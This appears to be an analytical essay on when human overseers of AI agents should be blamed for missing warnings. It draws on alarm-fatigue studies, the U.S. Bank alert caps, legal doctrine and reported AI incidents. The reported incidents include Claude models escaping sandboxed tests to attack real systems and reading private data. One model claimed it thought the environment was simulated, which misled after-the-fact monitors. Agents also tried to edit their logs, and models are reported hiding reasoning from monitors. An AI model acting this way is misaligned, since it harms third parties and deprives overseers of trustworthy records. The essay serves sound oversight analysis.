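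Reading alerts differs from scanning X-rays, so the laboratory percentages do not carry over to an alert queue. Hospital alarms are a closer comparison, because they also interrupt busy people. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew and colleagues, 2014) reports more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days from 461 intensive care patients in San Francisco. Of the 12,671 abnormal-heart-rhythm alarms the researchers checked, about 89% were false. After many false alarms, staff respond more slowly or silence the device, which is usually called alarm fatigue.

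The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, said in 2013 that it had received reports of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. It responded by requiring hospital leaders, from 2014, to make alarm safety a priority and to work out which signals were adding needless noise.

A monitor that raises no alerts can also mislead people. Automation bias, in a definition quoted by Sterz and colleagues, is the habit of relying on a system's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". An overseer with this habit will take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing happened. Bauer cites a 2023 trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee-ligament injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

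Most of these studies predate current agents, but newer evidence comes from people who supervise agents directly. In 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding exercise and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with one for a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

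Anthropic had a commercial reason to welcome that result. The testers also had little to lose in somebody else's practice environment, so a developer guarding their own database might do better. Still, the decline within sessions is what one would expect from approval fatigue. In Anthropic's data from real use, users approve nearly all permission requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests that people engage more when the question merits it.

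Fatigue is only part of the explanation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the task. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 96 of 238 overreaching ones, or 40%. The study took about 11 minutes, too short to exhaust anyone. Some of these participants may have liked the extra help, as 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% also let it read private messages.

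Another group in Yan's experiment set standing rules first, then saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. They approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were shown. The comparison is imperfect because their own rules determined which actions they saw, but it suggests that fewer prompts do not automatically produce better decisions.

Prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. A person who approves it has had very little notice of what that code will do.

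An overseer's own account of how carefully they checked isn't very reliable either. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible checks. Participants fixed the fault in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 79% of the tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was a better guide, averaging 10.8 minutes when they fixed the fault and 5.8 when they didn't. These times also suggest that five minutes per alert is optimistic.

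Participants in the same study caught half of the hidden faults in tasks immediately after a visible failure. When one trouble-free task came in between, they caught 1 in 11. The numbers are small, but reviewers should be cautious about assuming that an overseer who saw a failure in March was still alert in April.

If 86% of paid testers approve a dangerous command, an overseer who approves one is not unusually careless by the test of imagining a different competent person in the same job. A common failing can still be a person's fault. Most drivers speed, for example, and they are at fault because they choose their speed. Nobody can choose to be as alert at the three-hundredth prompt as at the first, but overseers can choose to stop, or to tell someone that they have begun clicking without reading.

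### When ignorance is someone's fault

The philosopher Holly Smith described the structure of these cases in *Culpable Ignorance* (1983). A person first does or omits something that leaves them knowing less than they should (the "benighting act"), and later does harm without realising it (the "unwitting wrongful act"). In one of her examples, a doctor damages a premature baby's eyes with too much oxygen because he has not read the journal issue that explained the danger. He means well and follows the best practice he knows when he treats the baby, but he made a mistake earlier by not reading the journal.

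It is easy to blame the doctor for not reading, but harder to say whether he is also to blame for the injury. Imagine a second doctor who left the same issue unread but happened to see no premature babies that month. If blame covers only the failure to read, the two doctors are equally at fault. If it also covers the injury, the first is more at fault, but only because he was unlucky. An inquiry into an AI agent makes the same choice when it decides whether to find the overseer negligent or treat them as having known, because only the second finding extends the blame to the harm.

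Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), argue that blame of this kind is much rarer than people think. Applied to the clinic case, their reasoning goes like this:

1. The team lead did not know about the test deletion, so the lead is to blame for letting the agent run only if the lead is to blame for not knowing.
2. The lead is to blame for not knowing only if some earlier act or omission led to it, such as failing to give the channel an owner, and the lead is to blame for that.
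3. If the lead did not realise that this was wrong either, the lead is to blame for it only if that ignorance was also the lead's fault, so the search moves to a still earlier failure.
4. The search can end in blame only at a moment when the lead did something while knowing it was wrong.

In many cases, nobody knowingly did wrong. People put off assigning an owner for the alerts because they are busy and it doesn't seem important. Even when someone did knowingly do wrong, an outsider will struggle to prove it, and Rosen concludes that we can rarely be confident that anyone is to blame.

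In *Who Knew?* (2009), George Sher rejects the starting point that people are responsible only for what they are aware of. In one of his examples, Alessandra leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school, gets caught up in a problem there, and forgets the dog. Her lapse can't be traced to an earlier bad decision. Sher still holds her responsible, because she had the information she needed, fell below a standard that applied to her, and did so as a result of her own attitudes and traits.

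A defender of the regress argument can answer that Alessandra did not choose those traits. That is a serious objection to punishing her, but a weaker one to the kind of finding most inquiries make. An employer can reasonably say that a lead managed a channel badly without showing that the lead ever knowingly did wrong.

Sher's account also shows when having too many alerts should excuse an overseer for missing one, because it ties responsibility to the person's own make-up. If nearly every competent reader would have missed alert number 640, the miss is evidence about the queue more than about the overseer. If nine in ten would have caught it, the overseer is responsible for the lapse.

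Smith's doctor committed both acts himself, but a company can divide them between two people. A manager sets the alert threshold and the staffing, and months later a reader misses the alert. The reader didn't choose to be uninformed, so an investigator who traces the ignorance to its source will reach the manager. The manager may also have an excuse, such as a refused budget request, and then the investigator has to look one level higher.

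Readers can also commit benighting acts, such as muting the channel or clicking "always allow" to stop the prompts. Skipping 900 alerts a day for months without telling anyone is a less obvious example. Readers can't fully control whether they stay alert, but they can report an impossible workload in one email. An overseer who sent that email has a much better claim to be excused than one who let everyone believe the queue was under control.

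### U.S. Bank's alert caps

A banking case shows what happens when a company limits its alerts to the number its staff can review. The US Bank Secrecy Act requires banks to monitor for money laundering and to report a transaction when they know, suspect or have "reason to suspect" that it involves illegal funds, a standard close to "reason to know". *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against U.S. Bancorp* (2018) reports two felony charges against the parent of U.S. Bank, then the fifth-largest bank in the country. Federal prosecutors agreed to defer the case for two years in return for $528 million and the company's acceptance of a detailed statement of facts.

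According to that statement, which the bank and the U.S. Attorney's Office agreed on, one part of the bank's monitoring software scored each transaction for how unusual it was for the customer. The bank set the software to produce a fixed number of alerts a month, instead of investigating every transaction above a chosen level of risk. It cut that number from 1,500 in 2004 to 500 by 2009, although the bank was growing. It also capped the number of alerts from the six rules that usually produced the most. In June 2013, one report on wire transfers listed more than 57,000 customers, some perhaps twice, and investigators reviewed fewer than 100. In 2012, the bank had 32 investigators and over $340 billion in assets.

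This case resembles the arithmetic above, except that the bank's own tests showed it could not dismiss almost all of those alerts as noise. Staff regularly investigated a few alerts from just below the cut-off. By October 2009 they had examined 47 and filed suspicious activity reports on 17, more than a third. In November 2011 the employee who ran the tests told the officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work that this rate had averaged between 30% and 80% over the past year for the four rules tested. The bank stopped the tests in about April 2012. According to the statement, the reason recorded in the minutes was a pretext, and the bank stopped mainly because the results kept showing a problem it lacked the staff to fix.

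Ending the tests was an almost pure benighting act, and the people involved understood what they were doing, so even Rosen's demanding standard would allow blame. The volume of alerts is a poor excuse when so many of the unread ones warrant a report. When the bank later re-examined just six months of activity, it generated 24,179 additional alerts, which led to 2,121 reports, or about one for every 11 alerts.

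In December 2009 the officer in charge wrote to the chief compliance officer that staff were "stretched dangerously thin" and requested a meeting. He got no reply and wrote again in April 2010, and several months later the bank hired two investigators. Those memos are the sort of evidence that should shift blame to his superiors, but they don't clear him entirely, because he later described the programme to a colleague as "smoke and mirrors" for the regulator's benefit. The chief compliance officer removed references to the caps from a presentation that two newly hired officers had prepared for the chief executive.

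FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that enforces the Act, imposed its own $185 million penalty, which added $70 million to the $528 million. In March 2020 it also fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. FinCEN said that two subordinates had told him they thought the caps made the monitoring system inadequate, and that the bank's regulator had warned the bank about the caps several times.

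The penalty supports holding the person who controls staffing and thresholds responsible, rather than the person who reads the alerts. But LaFontaine had been told about the problem, so the penalty is not an example of deeming someone to know. If he had approved a cap years earlier and heard nothing since, a reviewer could have faulted him for never asking what the cap excluded, which is negligence, but would have had much weaker grounds for saying that he knew.

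Every company has a cap on the alerts it reviews, even if it is only the point at which people stop reading. U.S. Bank's caps were indefensible because the bank set them by headcount, had evidence of what they excluded, and hid them. A software supplier whose on-call engineer can handle 20 alerts a day may reasonably tune its monitor to send 20, as long as it has some idea of what the monitor leaves out and will change the threshold or add people if the omissions turn out to be serious. *Oversight Has a Capacity* similarly treats oversight as a question of how to allocate limited attention.

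The statement of facts also describes a failure that had nothing to do with the number of alerts, because an investigator had already noticed and understood the problem. Scott Tucker, a longtime customer, ran an illegal lending business through his accounts at the bank. The bank reviewed those accounts in September 2011, and the investigator reported to supervisors that Tucker "really does hide behind a bunch of shell companies". The bank closed some of the accounts but filed no report until prosecutors served a subpoena in November 2013.

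### What is available among 481 million transcripts

No bank investigator could have read 57,000 files in a month, but software can now read far more transcripts than that. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into another company's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company then examined 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet during hacking exercises that were supposed to be sealed off. Within a day of starting, it had found three incidents in which Claude broke into the systems of real organisations.

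Anthropic had held the earliest of those transcripts since April. Their length and format were the same in July, but by then someone had a reason to ask whether any model had got onto the internet. Anthropic acknowledges that it and its evaluation partner could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that real-time monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Anthropic explained in a later assessment that the first search had also missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, because the company had relied on an AI agent to search quickly. Staff came across these transcripts in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. The transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, an early version of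 Claude Opus 4.6 had taken a password from a third party's system, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for simple signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

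At five minutes each, reading the 9.2 million flagged transcripts would have taken about 767,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work for one person. Almost nothing in this collection was available to anyone if "available" means that an overseer could have read the record, but nearly all of it was if the word means that a search could have found the record. The judges in the *Čelebići* appeal did not have to choose between these meanings, because a report on a commander's desk is available in both senses.

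The second meaning would attribute too much knowledge to an overseer. A search finds only what someone thought to ask for, and the right question looks obvious after an accident. Beforehand, the overseer could have asked 10,000 other questions about the same transcripts, and most would have turned up nothing. Still, an overseer who can search an archive in plain language has less excuse for ignorance than one who would have to read it.

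AI search also brings back the base-rate problem. If the second review had wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the 9.2 million transcripts, people would have had to read 9,200 false alarms, about 767 hours of work, to find a handful of real incidents. An AI reviewer can also be fooled. Anthropic tested new monitors that read models' reasoning and found that they would have missed the most worrying of the incidents, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that its environment was simulated.

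A sensible middle position is to expect more of overseers who can search logs easily, but only on questions they already had reason to ask. Anthropic, for example, had told its models that they had no internet access. Checking whether that was true required only a search for breaches of a limit the company had itself set, not foresight about any particular attack. If a competent overseer with the same search tools would have run that check routinely, failing to run it is neglect. Treating the overseer as having known requires more, such as a sign that the limit had failed. Either finding should state the date by which the search would have produced its answer.

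An overseer who searched and missed the item should be treated more leniently than one who never searched. Anthropic's first search was incomplete, but it was a real attempt, and the company disclosed the gap when it found it. Deeming overseers to know whatever a perfect search would have found would punish them for looking. But they should answer for an unreasonable search, such as one that left out a whole category of runs without anyone checking.

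A search after the event also cannot stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, added since, that blocks a suspected escape before it happens, ends the task and alerts a human. The harm has already been prevented when the alert arrives, so an hour's delay in reading it is much easier to forgive.

The number of transcripts does very little to excuse the clinic's software supplier. If it ran one agent a night for each of 300 clinics, nine nights would produce 2,700 transcripts, and an AI tool could check all of them for deletions outside the assigned folder in about an hour. In the version of the case with a readable log and no warning, the availability of such a tool makes the lead look more careless than they would have a few years ago, though it still doesn't show that the lead knew.

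## When logs are hard to understand or cannot be trusted

A person can find the right log entry with a search tool and still not understand it. Suppose the clinic's software supplier had no monitor, and the only trace of the test deletion was the line "uid=0 rm -rf /vol7/stg". An engineer would see that the administrator's account had deleted a folder and everything in it, but a team lead who came from customer support might not know what the line meant.

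Most people would call a log opaque if only engineers could understand it, but they also use the word when an agent's written reasoning omits what drove the agent, when a record is misleading, and when nobody kept a record at all. An inquiry should separate these cases. An entry that only engineers understand can give notice to one person and not to another. Nobody can learn of a particular danger from a missing log, but its absence may itself be a warning.

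### A complete log that the overseer cannot read

Whether an accurate but highly technical log gives notice depends on who had to read it. The *Čelebići* judges required an assessment of the superior's specific situation, and someone who cannot interpret an entry will not be alarmed by it, even if an engineer would be. The line above would not, by itself, give the lead from customer support reason to know that the agent had used an administrator's password to delete files.

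The lead did know, however, that the job included checking a log they couldn't read. An engineer or any current AI model could explain the line in a minute. The judges in the Hostages case expected a general who received an inadequate report to ask for more, and it seems fair to expect the same of an overseer who sees a puzzling log entry. It is less fair if the log contains 40,000 such lines and nothing distinguishes this one.

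Some of the blame may belong to whoever gave the lead a job they lacked the skills to do. How much depends on what the lead told other people. A lead who asked for training and never got it has a good excuse, but one who ticked "logs reviewed" on a form every Friday has a poor one, because colleagues would then have thought that someone competent was checking.

Plain-language summaries would help, but they can be wrong. If a summarising tool wrongly described the line as "removed temporary files", the lead could read the record but would have less reason to worry than before.

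### What written reasoning leaves out

Many agents write out their reasoning in ordinary language as they work, in text that researchers call the chain of thought. This text can help an overseer who doesn't understand the commands in a log see why the agent ran them. But it can be incomplete even when the log records every command. Anthropic acknowledges that models do not always write down all of their reasoning.

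An agent's written reasoning is still worth reading. *Monitoring Monitorability* finds that, in practical settings, monitors that read this reasoning do better than monitors that see only the agent's actions. It describes leading models as generally, though not perfectly, monitorable, and finds that longer reasoning is typically easier to monitor.

The outlook was worse by the end of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation that tests models before their release, defines monitorability in its *Technical primer* (2026) as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended. On 2 December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor,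 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

Logs may omit some of a model's reasoning because models can now do more without writing anything down. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best among the models tested was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. In simulated tests, they more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

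These tests are limited because the models were explicitly told to leave content out, and AISI gave no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. But 凤凰网 reports that AISI sees no sign of the trend reversing by itself.

OpenAI's findings also became less reassuring during 2026. In March, it reported that leading models were surprisingly bad at controlling what their written reasoning showed, and called this good news. Their control also declined with more training after the initial stage. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published by OpenAI in November, found that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and training on model-generated data can increase that control. Models that predict text better are also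 better at reasoning without writing it down. The study treats both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning. An overseer who relied on that reasoning in March therefore had better grounds for doing so than one who relies on it in December.

A reviewer should give much more weight to an incriminating chain of thought than to an innocent one. If the clinic's agent had written that it was about to use a password without permission, anyone who read this would have had strong notice, but a statement that it was only tidying up duplicates would have proved very little.

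How much the omission matters also depends on the kind of harm. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports on research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. If an agent recommends one medicine over another for a bad reason, the recommendation may look normal. But a deletion is visible in the record of commands, whatever the agent wrote about it. The lead needed to know that the agent had deleted files outside its folder, but not why.

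A workplace reviewer who asks only whether an agent exceeded its instructions or permissions can usually answer without knowing why it did so. In this respect, the review is easier than the war crimes trial in *Krnojelac*, where the judges needed some sign of a prohibited purpose.

An overseer cannot make a model write down reasoning it leaves out, so such gaps are seldom the overseer's fault. Someone else may be at fault if the company had no other safeguard.

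### Records that mislead

A misleading record can do more damage than an incomplete one because it gives people a reason to stop looking. In one incident from Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity evaluations, a configuration error left Claude Mythos 5 connected to the internet. The model attacked real systems while writing throughout the run that it believed it was in a simulation.

Anthropic's new reasoning monitors, which read a transcript only after the run has ended, caught the other incidents but would have missed this one, because the stated belief led them to classify the behaviour as harmless. Anthropic's monitors that block actions during a run caught the behaviour reliably. But an overseer who had only the after-the-fact monitors would have received no alert, and would have had no obvious reason to suspect that one was missing.

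People accepted the same explanation. In its first report, on 30 July, Anthropic wrote that Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it took them for part of the exercise. It has since said it should have avoided such strong claims based solely on "what Claude said it believed". When its researchers re-ran parts of the transcript with clearer signs that the environment was real, the model's behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

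Another Anthropic experiment is more useful for judging overseers. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results of individual actions from the run, without the preceding text. The copies were much more likely to conclude that the system was real. The transcript therefore contained good evidence of the danger, but the surrounding reasoning drew attention away from it.

A reviewer can use that method by removing the agent's explanations from the transcript, giving a competent person the remaining commands and results, and asking whether anything looks alarming. If something does, the agent's reassuring commentary only partly excuses an overseer whose job was to read transcripts. If the results themselves were false, the overseer had no notice unless something else cast doubt on them.

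The overseer should still be partly excused. Anthropic has specialists, full transcripts and tools for examining a model's internal activity, yet its first account still relied too heavily on the model's explanation. A team lead at a small software company who accepted a similar explanation was not obviously careless. Asking the agent for the truth might not have helped either. Mythos 5 answered follow-up questions inconsistently and was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

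Agents have also tried to alter records of their activity, though *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that investigators did not see them successfully edit the authoritative transcripts. An overseer who learns of such an attempt has notice that every record the agent could have reached is in doubt. Saying that the logs looked fine is a weak defence until someone checks those records against a copy the agent could not change.

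An overseer who had no sign of tampering is much less to blame than one who did. The Australian officers who received soldiers' boilerplate reports could compare them with complaints from Afghans, but an overseer may have nothing to compare a false log with. In that case, the blame belongs mainly to whoever let the agent write to its own log.

### When nobody kept a record

If no log exists, an overseer cannot learn from it that an agent misused a password on a particular night, and a reviewer cannot use it to determine what the overseer would have found. The reviewer should not assume that the log would have contained the worst plausible entry, at least when judging someone who had no say over what the company kept.

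When a log is missing, it is often easier to find out why than to find out what it would have contained. A supplier may have deleted its transcripts after 30 days under an ordinary retention rule. Someone may never have switched logging on, or switched it off last week. The law does not always set a standard for judging these choices. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that US state AI laws require developers to report safety incidents but not to keep particular evidence.

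A gap in the logs is sometimes a warning. If the clinic's agent has produced a log every night for a year and produces none on Tuesday, a lead who notices should ask what happened. The cause might be something minor, like a full disk, but finding out takes ten minutes. When a system has never kept logs, a night without one is no warning. The problem then is that the overseer is running an agent without being able to see what it does, and they may have known this from the start.

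### Does opacity excuse the overseer or make things worse?

An overseer's defenders will say that people cannot be on notice of what they cannot read. This follows fairly directly from the tribunals' rule, since a line of code, an innocent-sounding chain of thought or an empty folder does not alarm someone with no other reason for concern.

Critics will reply that the original fault was running agents that nobody could monitor. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) argues that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability, and that AI must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. If opacity always excused people, a company would have a good reason to buy the agent that was hardest to monitor.

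Both arguments are sound, but they concern different decisions and often different people. The defence is about the nine days before the clinic lost its records, and it works well for an on-call responder who had no part in choosing the agent and never received an intelligible warning. The criticism is about the decision to approve the deployment, so it works well against an executive who chose to go without readable logs to save €200 a month.

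The critics' argument has the same structure, and so the same limit, as culpable ignorance, in which an earlier bad choice leaves a person unable to see a later danger. The executive who declined the readable logs may have been negligent, but still did not know that the agent would use an administrator's password. Treating the choice as knowledge would make the executive answerable for everything the agent later did, including things no log would have revealed.

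Some opacity is also unavoidable. No one who runs an advanced agent in late 2026 can read all of its reasoning, and AISI's findings suggest that this will get worse. If that alone counted as fault, every overseer of such an agent would always be at fault.

It is fairer to judge the company by what it allowed the agent to do despite having a limited view of it. The supplier could have confined the agent to one folder and kept a backup that the agent could not touch. With those limits, the agent's reasons would have mattered much less. Using an unreadable agent is a mistake, but giving it an administrator's password is a worse one. Someone who knew about both the password and the missing logs is hard to excuse, even if they never saw a warning.

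### Wilful blindness and a copied deep fryer

In *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A.* (2011), a patent case, the U.S. Supreme Court gave the clearest American account of when wilful blindness counts as knowledge.

SEB, a French company, invented and patented a fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, bought one locally and copied everything except its cosmetic features. Because that fryer was made for a foreign market, it had no US patent markings. Pentalpha then hired an attorney to check whether it could lawfully sell its own version, but didn't tell him it had copied SEB's. He missed the patent and wrote a letter clearing the product.

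SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing American retailers to infringe its patent. The Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowing that the sales infringe. Pentalpha said it had not known of the patent until April 1998, when it heard about a lawsuit against one of its customers. The lower court had found that Pentalpha "deliberately disregarded a known risk" before then, and called this a form of actual knowledge.

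The Supreme Court rejected that test as too loose. A person can know of a risk without thinking it likely, and can be indifferent to it without doing anything to stay ignorant. According to the Court, wilful blindness requires that the defendant:

1. believed there was a high probability that a fact existed; and
2. took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

This leaves out people who are negligent, and also people who are merely reckless, meaning that they know of a substantial and unjustified risk.

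Pentalpha still lost, because its chief executive, John Sham, held US patents himself and knew that products for overseas markets usually carry no US markings. The judges could think of no reason for him not to tell the attorney about the copying, except to be able to deny knowledge later. Justice Kennedy dissented, arguing that the statute required knowledge and that wilful blindness is not knowledge.

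Sham's silence has a parallel in AI oversight. A company might hire outside experts to review an agent, giving them every log except those from the night of the test deletion. The experts' favourable report would be evidence against whoever chose the logs, if that person had realised what the missing ones probably contained.

Switching off logging is more common, and the reasons for it range from sensible housekeeping to wanting to stay ignorant. The table applies the Supreme Court's test to the clinic case by analogy.

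| What the lead did | Believed misuse was highly probable? | Deliberately avoided finding out? | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off logging to save on storage, with no sign of trouble | No | No | Negligence at most |
| Heard that the agent was "doing odd things" and switched off logging to avoid hearing more | Doubtful | Yes | Perhaps recklessness |
| Read the warning, thought the agent was probably still using the password, and switched off logging before the next run | Yes | Yes | Wilful blindness |
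| Inherited a system without logs and had no suspicions | No | No | None at first, and negligence if the lead left it that way for too long |
| Inherited the same system, came to think misuse was likely, and turned down an engineer's offer to restore logging | Yes | Probably | Probably wilful blindness |

In *Čelebići*, the tribunal's exception for deliberate avoidance covered superiors who merely refrained from finding out, whereas the Supreme Court required active efforts to avoid knowing and a belief close to certainty. A lead who avoids learning more after hearing a vague rumour is therefore less likely to be deemed to know under the Supreme Court's test. A workplace reviewer can follow the tribunal and still record how strong the suspicion was, since someone who feared one particular misuse behaved worse than someone who disliked bad news in general.

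The American test is most helpful for inherited systems. A new lead who finds logging switched off has not taken any step to avoid the truth, and should not answer for a predecessor's motives. That protection weakens with time. The missing logs are still the predecessor's doing after a week, but by six months they are also the new lead's choice. That choice is careless unless the new lead had come to suspect something specific.

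Timing is usually the best evidence of motive. If a settings history showed that the lead disabled logging two hours after opening the warning and re-enabled it after the nightly run, saving money on storage would be an implausible explanation. U.S. Bank's decision to end its tests of unread alerts was also suspicious because it followed repeated bad results.

### When the law can do without a finding of knowledge

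Victims often need compensation more than they need to know what an overseer was thinking. Evidence rules can help them when the records are incomprehensible or missing. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the revised Product Liability Directive, contains several such rules. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026.

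Suppose the clinic's supplier launches an app for pet owners in 2027, and the app's agent destroys one owner's private photographs. The owner can use the directive because she is a private individual, unlike the clinic. She still has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, even though most of the evidence is on the supplier's servers.

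If the claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider trade secrets. The court can also require the supplier to present the evidence in an "easily accessible and easily understandable manner" if the cost and effort are proportionate. The supplier might then have to explain a log line such as "uid=0 rm -rf /vol7/stg" instead of just handing it over.

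If the supplier fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the app was defective. The same presumption applies if the owner shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use, or that the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. The supplier can rebut any of these presumptions.

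The law firm CMS expects the presumption to put pressure on manufacturers, who may be tempted into massive disclosures that do not always help the claimant. A supplier that handed over 300 transcripts of 2.5 million tokens each would have disclosed the evidence but made it very hard to find. A court can partly address this by demanding an understandable presentation, but it has to be willing to use that power.

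The problem is harder if the supplier never kept logs. The duty covers only evidence at the defendant's disposal, so, read literally, it does not penalise a supplier that recorded nothing. The owner would have to rely on another rule, which requires the court to presume a defect, causation or both if they are excessively difficult to prove, in particular because of technical complexity, and she shows that they are likely. A supplier without logs would also find it hard to rebut the presumption.

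None of these rules concerns what an overseer knew. The directive imposes liability on manufacturers, importers and certain other businesses in the supply chain, so a team lead employed by the supplier is not a defendant. Even the defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge, so a manufacturer cannot use it by showing that its own staff were unaware. If the supplier lost the case because it could not produce a log, it would be wrong to cite the judgment in a disciplinary hearing as proof that the lead knew about the danger.

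The directive's phrase "should reasonably have become aware" applies only to the victim. She has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the business responsible.

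## What an overseer must do once on notice

If the clinic's team lead had read the warning on the first morning, replied "Let's all be careful with permissions" and gone back to work, nobody could have accused the lead of failing to look. But the agent would still have had the administrator's password and would still have deleted the treatment records nine days later.

In the tribunals' terms, the lead would have failed on the third element of superior responsibility, the duty to take "necessary and reasonable measures".

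### What the tribunals required

In the judgments collected by Case Matrix Network, a measure is necessary if it is appropriate for carrying out a superior's duty and shows a genuine attempt to do so. It is reasonable if it lies within the superior's material power. The judges who tried Radovan Karadžić, the wartime Bosnian Serb leader, gave examples: investigating effectively, giving specific orders to stop and making sure people follow them, protesting, disciplining offenders, and reporting to an authority that is likely to act.

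An overseer's minimum duty is to inquire. Pavle Strugar's trial judges held that a commander whose information shows a clear prospect of crimes must "at least investigate", even if he isn't certain. The judges did not list securing evidence as a separate measure, but several judgments require the superior to establish the facts, which is difficult once the evidence is gone.

The measures also have to be specific. During the Rwandan genocide, Matthieu Ngirumpatse, who had authority over the Interahamwe militia in Kigali, told its members to "opt for the path of security" and said that thieves should stop stealing. The judges held that the only reasonable measure was an unequivocal message to stop massacring Tutsi civilians. The stakes in the clinic case are far lower, but "let's all be careful" is likewise inadequate because it doesn't tell anyone what to do.

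A superior with less power has fewer steps to take, since the law does not demand the impossible. Emmanuel Bagambiki, a Rwandan prefect, suspended a mayor for his role in a massacre. The prosecution could not show what further punishment a prefect could impose, so the judges did not find that he had failed to punish the mayor. A superior who can only report a crime may satisfy the duty by reporting it. But a lack of formal authority does not excuse someone who could in fact have intervened.

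Appeal judges at the Yugoslavia tribunal said that reporting to the authorities is not enough if the superior knows that they aren't functioning or that the investigation will be a sham. But trial judges in the *Popović* case held that a superior who reports properly is not responsible for a bad investigation that he neither caused nor could have anticipated.

An on-call responder at the clinic's supplier who couldn't withdraw passwords would have done enough by stopping the agent for the night and phoning the lead. Emailing a lead known to be on holiday would not have been enough. The lead had to get the password withdrawn, or take the agent out of service until someone could do it. General precautions would not have replaced that step. The judges in the *Halilović* case distinguished a commander's general duty to keep troops trained and orderly from the specific duty to prevent a crime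 he has reason to expect, and held that fulfilling the first does not excuse failing in the second.

### Why a later correction does not cure a failure to stop

The tribunals treated preventing and punishing as separate duties because they arise at different times. The duty to prevent begins when the superior knows or has reason to know that a subordinate is about to commit a crime. It ends when the crime is complete, and the duty to punish begins only then. The trial judges in *Blaškić* held that a superior who could have prevented a crime "cannot make up for the failure to act by punishing the subordinates afterwards".

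Suppose the lead withdraws the password within an hour of the second deletion, recovers what can be recovered and phones the clinic before it opens. This good conduct may justify a lighter sanction, but it doesn't change the finding about the previous nine days. A reviewer should therefore assess the two periods separately, and should treat doing nothing after the loss as a second failure.

The two duties overlap more for agents than for soldiers. On the first morning, the test deletion had already happened, but the records had not yet been lost. Withdrawing the password then would have corrected the cause of the test deletion and prevented the loss of the records.

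Judges also recognised a duty to stop crimes in progress, which they treated as part of prevention. If an agent starts deleting the records of 300 clinics one by one at 1:00, a responder who wakes at 1:10 is too late to save the first few clinics' records but can still save the rest.

### The Bemba appeal

Jean-Pierre Bemba's acquittal in 2018 depended mainly on the measures he took. His troops spent about five months in the Central African Republic in 2002 and 2003, while he was mostly across the border in Congo. When allegations of murder, rape and pillage reached him, he set up inquiries, had seven soldiers court-martialled, warned his troops in a speech, and wrote to a United Nations representative and a human rights federation. The trial judges called this response grossly inadequate.

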